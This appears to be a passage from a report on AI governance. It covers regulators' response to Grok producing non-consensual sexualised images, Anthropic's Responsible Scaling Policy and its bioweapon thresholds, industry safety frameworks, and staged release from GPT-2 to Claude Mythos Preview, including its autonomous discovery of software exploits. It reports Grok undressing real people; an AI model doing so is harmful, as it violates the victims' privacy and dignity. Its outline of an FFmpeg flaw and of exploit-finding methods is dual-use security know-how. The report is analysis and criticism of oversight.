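Regulators with formal procedures took much longer. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns* reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then it had found a weakness in X's age checks for pornography that was not directly connected to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X about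 the images.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Vergnolle, the case was still undecided in December.

A court acted sooner. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, sued with a victim support fund because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI to stop Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent and from producing child abuse material. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still exploit it this way. The penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

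In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner had recommended they suspend it until safeguards were in place. Sexualised fakes of famous women were still on Grok that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

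Legislation came last, when the EU added a ban on nudification tools to a bill already under way. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) explains that the bill, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, also postponed other AI duties by up to 16 months. The bill became law in July, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

| Restriction | Date in 2026 | Days after 31 December 2025 | Effect |
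|---|---|---|---|
| X limits Grok's public image-making to paying users | 8 January | 8 | Volume falls sharply, other routes stay open |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 10 | Users there lose access until 1 February |
| X bars revealing pictures of real people | 14 January | 14 | Most public bikini edits stop, app and website unaffected |
| Amsterdam court order | 26 March | 85 | Daily penalties, in the Netherlands only |
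| EU ban on nudification tools | 2 December | 336 | Applies across the EU, enforcement uneven |

Every delay is about eight months longer if counted from the first reports in May 2025. Even the eight-day response, which was very fast for regulation, came too late for most of the victims. At 200,000 sexualised images a day, Grok had posted about 1.6 million by then.

### Which trigger would have worked earlier?

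Grok's image editing would not have triggered the capability thresholds that AI companies write for catastrophic risks. Those thresholds typically concern abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure, and a model with neither ability can still undress a person in a photograph. The EU's extra duties for the largest general-purpose models would not have helped much either, since they depend on training compute. These thresholds are meant for a few events that would each be terrible, whereas the Grok images caused harm through their number and required no scientific advance. A risk threshold like the ones Koessler and colleagues recommend could cover such a case, but only if a regulator limited the total harm from image abuse as well as the chance of a disaster.

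European law already contained a better trigger. The Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess a new function before launch if the function would have a critical impact on the platform's risks. This duty applies when the product changes, even if the underlying ability is not new. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists it among the duties X may have breached. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The weak point was the evidence, because X chose which services to examine.

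Testers could have gathered that evidence before launch by giving Grok photographs of clothed, consenting adults and asking it to undress them. Offlimits later showed in court that Grok could turn photographs of clothed women into topless ones, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes*. If a rule had kept image editing off until the model reliably refused such requests, failing the test would have delayed the launch. The test would have been a small burden on xAI compared with a biology trial that takes a year.

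Reports of harm can also serve as a trigger. Suppose a rule had given xAI 30 days from the first reports in May 2025 to stop the undressing or withdraw the function. The deadline would have passed in June, more than six months before the surge, although the fix would also have had to cover December's new editing feature. An alarm based on volume would have been less useful. The rise in Grok's output from about 35,000 images a day to an average of 490,000 was easy to notice, but the abuse was already happening by then.

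### Was existing law enough?

Some critics think the main problem was slow enforcement rather than a lack of rules. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing the ones Europe has, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. Making and sharing such fakes was already illegal in the Netherlands, and the Amsterdam court needed no new statute. The Canadian commissioner relied on a general privacy law. In Britain, platforms had had a duty since March 2025 to protect users from intimate image abuse and child abuse material, and Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

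The first days of the new EU ban also suggest that enforcing a law is harder than passing it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained accessible in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

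But existing law did have gaps. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains that Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images but could not include xAI, because the UK's Online Safety Act limits the regulator's powers over pictures made with a standalone chatbot. Grok's own app and website, where some of the worst material appeared, fell largely outside the case. In 2025 Britain had passed a law against creating intimate images without consent, but it was not yet in force when the surge began. On 12 January ministers promised to bring it into force.

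Legal definitions also left gaps. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, but it covers only nudity or sexual conduct, so most bikini pictures fall outside it. In spring 2026, Canadian legislators amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images but voted down a wider version that would have included transparent swimwear and pictures of women covered in blood or bruises. The Brussels Times describes the EU ban as covering intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts, so many of the three million images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted may remain lawful under it.

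The most useful addition in the EU ban is a duty on the maker of the tool. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers both systems built to produce such content and systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent it. A regulator can therefore act on a missing safeguard without tracing every picture and user.

On balance, the critics are right about X itself, where platform duties already applied and nobody enforced them in time. They are less convincing about standalone tools. Slow enforcement also has causes that are hard to remove and would affect a new ban too. Before deciding, Ofcom must set out provisional findings and let the company respond, which protects companies from hasty or mistaken penalties. Political pressure also slows enforcement. In September 2026 the US government asked a court to let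 it intervene on X's side against an earlier EU fine of €120 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

### Labels on political video

Generated political video is harder to regulate because much of it is lawful speech. American states have therefore mostly required labels or restricted deceptive fakes close to an election. In August 2025, before the 2026 midterm campaign, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label the deepfakes, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted people who distribute them, and the judge found that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. There was also no AI-specific federal election rule, because the Federal Election Commission had declined to write one in 2024. Timing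 makes the problem worse than for most advertising, because a penalty imposed after election day cannot change how people voted.

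## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and biological weapons risk

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised to strengthen its safeguards before its models became dangerous enough to need stronger ones. The policy was the first safety framework that an AI company put into practice. Anthropic tried to decide in advance how to handle a harm nobody had yet seen, whereas regulators reacted to Grok's images after millions had spread. Biological weapons have been the policy's main test. The company put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, and in February 2026 it dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

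### Karnofsky's if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if", or tripwire, is reached when the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

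The "then" allows the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and requires it to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its model approached the tripwire.

Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about the future can still agree on such a rule, because it requires safeguards soon if dangerous models arrive soon and costs little more than testing if they never arrive. A company can also use the rule to work out which safeguards it should already be hiring people to build.

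It is hard to know whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would ask determined novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. A laboratory trial like the one in Boston approximates it. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat, see which steps the novices need help with, and turn those conversations into quick tests.

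Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were even simpler, and much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology almost certainly can't guide someone through making a virus, so a bad score lets the developer rule out the danger, but a good score is much less conclusive. That limitation didn't matter while models were weak, but it became a serious problem for Anthropic once models improved. Karnofsky's partial solution is to leave a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near instead of waiting for proof.

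### The policy of 2023

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, and Anthropic began by testing whether models could help with biological weapons. ASL-3 required security that would make terrorists and criminals unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and make theft significantly expensive for a state. It also required strong measures against misuse, including limits on how long Anthropic could take to respond to a jailbreak.

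In its original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this system of levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

The policy also required the company to run its tests at least every three months. The tests had to give warning before a model reached a threshold, with a sixfold margin in effective compute (a measure that combines computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it).

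In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed these rules. Its latest tests were three days late. Some left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had led to hurried work, and it dropped the numerical margin because nobody could estimate it reliably.

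The same revision replaced the preset tests with a requirement that Anthropic make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to apply the stricter safeguards, and this rule decided the outcome the following spring.

### Activating ASL-3

Anthropic started work on the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards before any model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company expected that models in the near future might. On 22 May 2025, it released the stronger of two new models, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 and the other, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

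Before the release, the company had experts probe the models for dangerous knowledge, tested the models on long virology tasks and ran a small uplift trial. Participants in the trial had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4, about 2.5 times the control group's score.

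This test covered only planning, and participants did not have to grow cells or assemble DNA. The Boston trial suggests how much can go wrong after planning. But the result was large enough that Anthropic could no longer argue that Opus 4 was far below the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required ASL-3, and under the policy this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards.

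Acting on such doubtful evidence can be sensible if the safeguards are cheap. Suppose a filter costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a model that had crossed the threshold. The filter is worth its cost if there is more than a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the only way to prevent the same harm were a pause costing $600 million, the chance would have to be above 60%, so test results that justify a filter may not justify a pause.

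The main new measure against misuse was a set of classifiers to detect content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's 2024 plans had described them as one of four layers of defence. In the other three, vetted users could apply for looser settings, slower and more thorough checks would look for anything the live classifiers had missed, and the company would patch any jailbreak that was found and retrain the classifiers to recognise it. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks.

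*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes security limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. Model weights are very large files, so a lower limit makes them slower to copy and gives the security team longer to notice a theft. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but more than nine days at 10.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The previous version already did not require protection against insiders working for the most sophisticated states. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that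 worked for everyone was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

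The company's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) also said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, and laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question.

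Anthropic had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were ambiguous and persuaded few people. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Anthropic also had safeguards in mind for later levels that no single company could implement alone. RAND has described a level of security that could stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, and concluded that it is not currently possible and will probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

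Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when its safeguards are weaker than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control. But the policy defines "highly capable" by the automation of AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not trigger a delay in either case.

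The conditions about competitors are also hard to verify, as the company admits. They may soon matter, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

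Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the February change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also worries that other companies will see no reason to make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as binding. Defenders answered that the company had always reserved the right to revise it, particularly if competitors made no similar promise.

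The competition argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a less careful rival. But Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Announcing the change early was more honest than waiting until a finished model was ready to launch, but it also meant that the promise was never tested. Every company can also use the competition argument to excuse itself, a weakness that Koessler and colleagues saw in comparisons with competitors.

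In place of the general promise, Anthropic now publishes reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, it must be approved by both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of these goals in October 2026 by developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders combined.

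### The biology thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

The lower level, which Anthropic calls CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Models at this level get the ASL-3 protections. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

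The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic has changed its definition. In version 3.0, it covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can stand in for scarce experts and enable a well-funded team to carry out the whole process, from designing the weapon to releasing it. There may be only a few hundred such experts in the world. The weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

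Anthropic said that the change made the threshold fit the real danger better. The new version is easier to reach in that it covers less destructive weapons, but harder in that it requires much more help from the model. The second change could matter a great deal. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the wording it had dropped. Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, which also depended on how destructive the weapons could be, but Anthropic would have had a harder time arguing that the model was below it.

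The next two models also stayed below the higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this judgment "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company had participants work on a demanding scenario involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report from this exercise or earlier ones scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often misjudged which technical details mattered and how original an idea was.

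*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the model was probably below the threshold. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an intuitive judgment, without saying what result would have changed it. The time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a doubling or a tenfold increase would have been enough to cross the threshold. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that, say, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing it, outsiders could check its decision.

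He also doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in danger. Scores have risen gradually, with each new model looking only slightly more dangerous than the last. But somebody may find a way around the models' weaknesses, and the danger could then rise much faster than the scores did. For example, a specialist who supplied the missing judgment might get far more from an existing model than the participants did. Repeating the tests after release would help if the company could still tighten its safeguards.

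Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology filters, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can therefore tighten the filters or withdraw someone's access without retraining the model.

### How other developers' frameworks compare

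METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still included the promise to pause that a later version dropped.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
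| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, but only nine say what level of model capability would require more. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, so their frameworks lack the triggering condition that an if-then commitment needs. All the frameworks allow for revision, but four set no conditions for halting development. Only seven companies commit to guarding against weak elicitation, where tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

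Even companies with similar thresholds use different baselines. OpenAI judges whether a model meets its threshold for helping novices make known weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for its higher threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines are fixed, which avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so its baseline could rise as competitors release stronger models. The same model might therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's.

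Anthropic is partly responsible for the shared structure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies have since built biological weapons classifiers like Anthropic's. This is some evidence that voluntary rules can spread. But companies may have copied the least demanding parts, since all the frameworks include safeguards and revision clauses but not all include promises to stop.

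### Can a company bind itself?

Like other developers with safety frameworks, Anthropic judges its own models, and it can change the policy. Critics argue that such a policy cannot really bind the company. Anthropic replies that nobody could have written the right policy in 2023, and that sticking to a bad one would waste effort without making anyone safer. The record of revisions, drawn mostly from the policy's own changelog, gives some support to both sides.

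| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests, not automatically to ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 | The company must argue that a model is well below each threshold, not just run preset tests | Stricter, but harder for outsiders to check |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
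| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | General promise to pause ends, regular risk reports begin | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
| May 2026 | New definition of the novel-weapons threshold | Mixed |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance, see fully unredacted risk reports | Looser |

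Anthropic's reply is most convincing about the tests. The 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, but the company later concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify that standard. A fixed pass mark on a written biology test would also have become useless once models passed most such tests. Old rules can also be too weak. Language models in 2023 mostly answered questions in a chat window, so a test written for them might have missed the danger from a model that can operate laboratory software.

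The critics are more convincing about timing. A company has little to gain from changing a threshold that its models are far from reaching. But in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard. Its reasons may have been sincere, but when a revision both corrects a standard and benefits the company, outsiders have no good way to tell which reason led to it. AI companies release new models every few months, so almost any revision will come shortly before a launch.

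One remedy would be to let a company tighten its rules immediately but make it wait six months before any loosening takes effect. Under this rule, the October 2024 change would have caused little trouble, since Anthropic's models had not yet reached the thresholds. The insider exclusion would not have applied until November 2025, so Anthropic would have had to defend the weights against insiders, delay Opus 4 or openly break its own policy. However, a company would also have to keep following a plainly mistaken rule for six months. Letting an outside body approve urgent exceptions could reduce this problem.

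The policy has had some effect. In 2025 Anthropic applied expensive safeguards to a model that might not have needed them, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. It also publishes its revisions to the policy, which is why critics can list them. But the company found that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost, so the activation is evidence that the policy can make Anthropic spend money on safeguards. The February revision suggests that the policy could not make the company give up a lead over its competitors.

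Karnofsky presented voluntary commitments partly as a way to test rules that governments might later enforce. Anthropic now takes a similar view, writing in its policy that outside parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. California has taken a partial step in this direction with a law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, although the companies still choose the thresholds.

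## Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In an early example of staged release, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 one size at a time in 2019 because it worried about machine-written propaganda. Seven years later, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

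GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI published the smallest and held back the others. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the delay gave OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next, and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read.

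| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, one of four outside groups that studied the model between releases. OpenAI gave these partners the larger versions under a non-commercial legal agreement, or let them generate text through a secure interface.

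In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. The researchers later automated the selection and found that readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The largest version of GPT-2 scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the second largest, and OpenAI took this small gap as a reason to release it. But the second largest, released earlier, had itself raised the score, and the two increases together came to 0.84 points.

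OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which a model wrote 10,000 and people wrote the rest, using a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. The detector would catch 9,500 of the model's posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 that people wrote. At 99.9% accuracy, it would still wrongly flag 990.

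Researchers at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. They fine-tuned copies of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each copy produced fairly consistent propaganda. Fine-tuning also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise.

Meanwhile, OpenAI watched forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no sign that anyone had written code for it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method would miss states and sophisticated criminals, who don't usually discuss their plans in public. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

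### Was the caution worth it?

Some critics thought OpenAI's caution was publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound powerful. The claim was memorable enough that The Next Web headlined its article on the final release *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI's own monitoring gives the critics some support, because Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage had prompted the talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. This doesn't prove that the company was insincere. OpenAI did give outsiders the means to study the model, and it published samples of the model's output for people building detectors.

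A better objection is that the last months of delay protected very little. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released models larger than GPT-2 before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The process also had no definite trigger for a change of plan. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could lead to one, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse would be enough. It could not have taken back copies that people had already downloaded.

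*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as one of a range of options between keeping a system private and publishing everything. Another is hosted access, where people use a model on the developer's computers without receiving its weights. The developer can then watch for misuse, add filters and close accounts, but these safeguards fail if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access and planned to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, whereas serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

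### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company used it to search for zero-days. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

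One of the bugs was in FFmpeg, which many online services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in this table meant "no slice", which caused no trouble because real videos have only a few slices per picture. But an attacker could make a picture with so many slices that one received that number, and FFmpeg would then write data outside the memory set aside for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The bug had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, although Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical.

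A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings.

An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to use it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But the test was easier than a real attack. According to Mythos Preview's system card, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what malicious code can reach, and almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when those two flaws were removed.

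In external testing, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

The model could also help people with little security training. Anthropic engineers with no formal security background asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws, so the company couldn't easily have removed its ability to exploit flaws without damaging its ability to repair them.

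### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its most restrictive release up to then was therefore a voluntary response to a danger that the policy did not govern.

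This let Anthropic respond to what it found without first revising its policy. But the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model, and it gave no criteria for lifting the restriction. Anthropic said only that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less capable model.

### The case for a head start

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input and wait for it to crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to test important software. The dangerous period is the transition, when attackers may learn to use the new tools before defenders have repaired old code. Releasing the model to defenders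 first is meant to give them time to make those repairs before attackers have equal tools, although rivals' open releases can shorten that time.

A head start reduces risk only if defenders find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. If defenders use the delay to find 80% of the flaws that attackers would later discover, fix half of those and get each fix onto 70% of the affected machines, they remove 28% of the exposure (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7). A better model that found every flaw would raise this to 35%. Fixing 80% of the flaws found by the old model would raise it to about 45%. When repair is the slowest step, helping with repair reduces risk more than finding more flaws.

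Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published fix can lead an attacker to the flaw it repairs. A model that can read the fix may help the attacker exploit machines that haven't installed it sooner. An organisation that updates slowly can therefore be at greater risk for a while after the fix is released.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, had 11 launch partners. They were three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The idea was to start with widely used code, because one repair to Windows or Linux can protect many users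 outside the programme.

Participants could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws and test their defences. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It monitored participants' requests for signs of misuse but did not block them automatically, since writing an exploit can be a legitimate way to check whether a flaw is serious.

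In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which also cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

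Some partners soon had results. In its May update, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

### Counting the repairs

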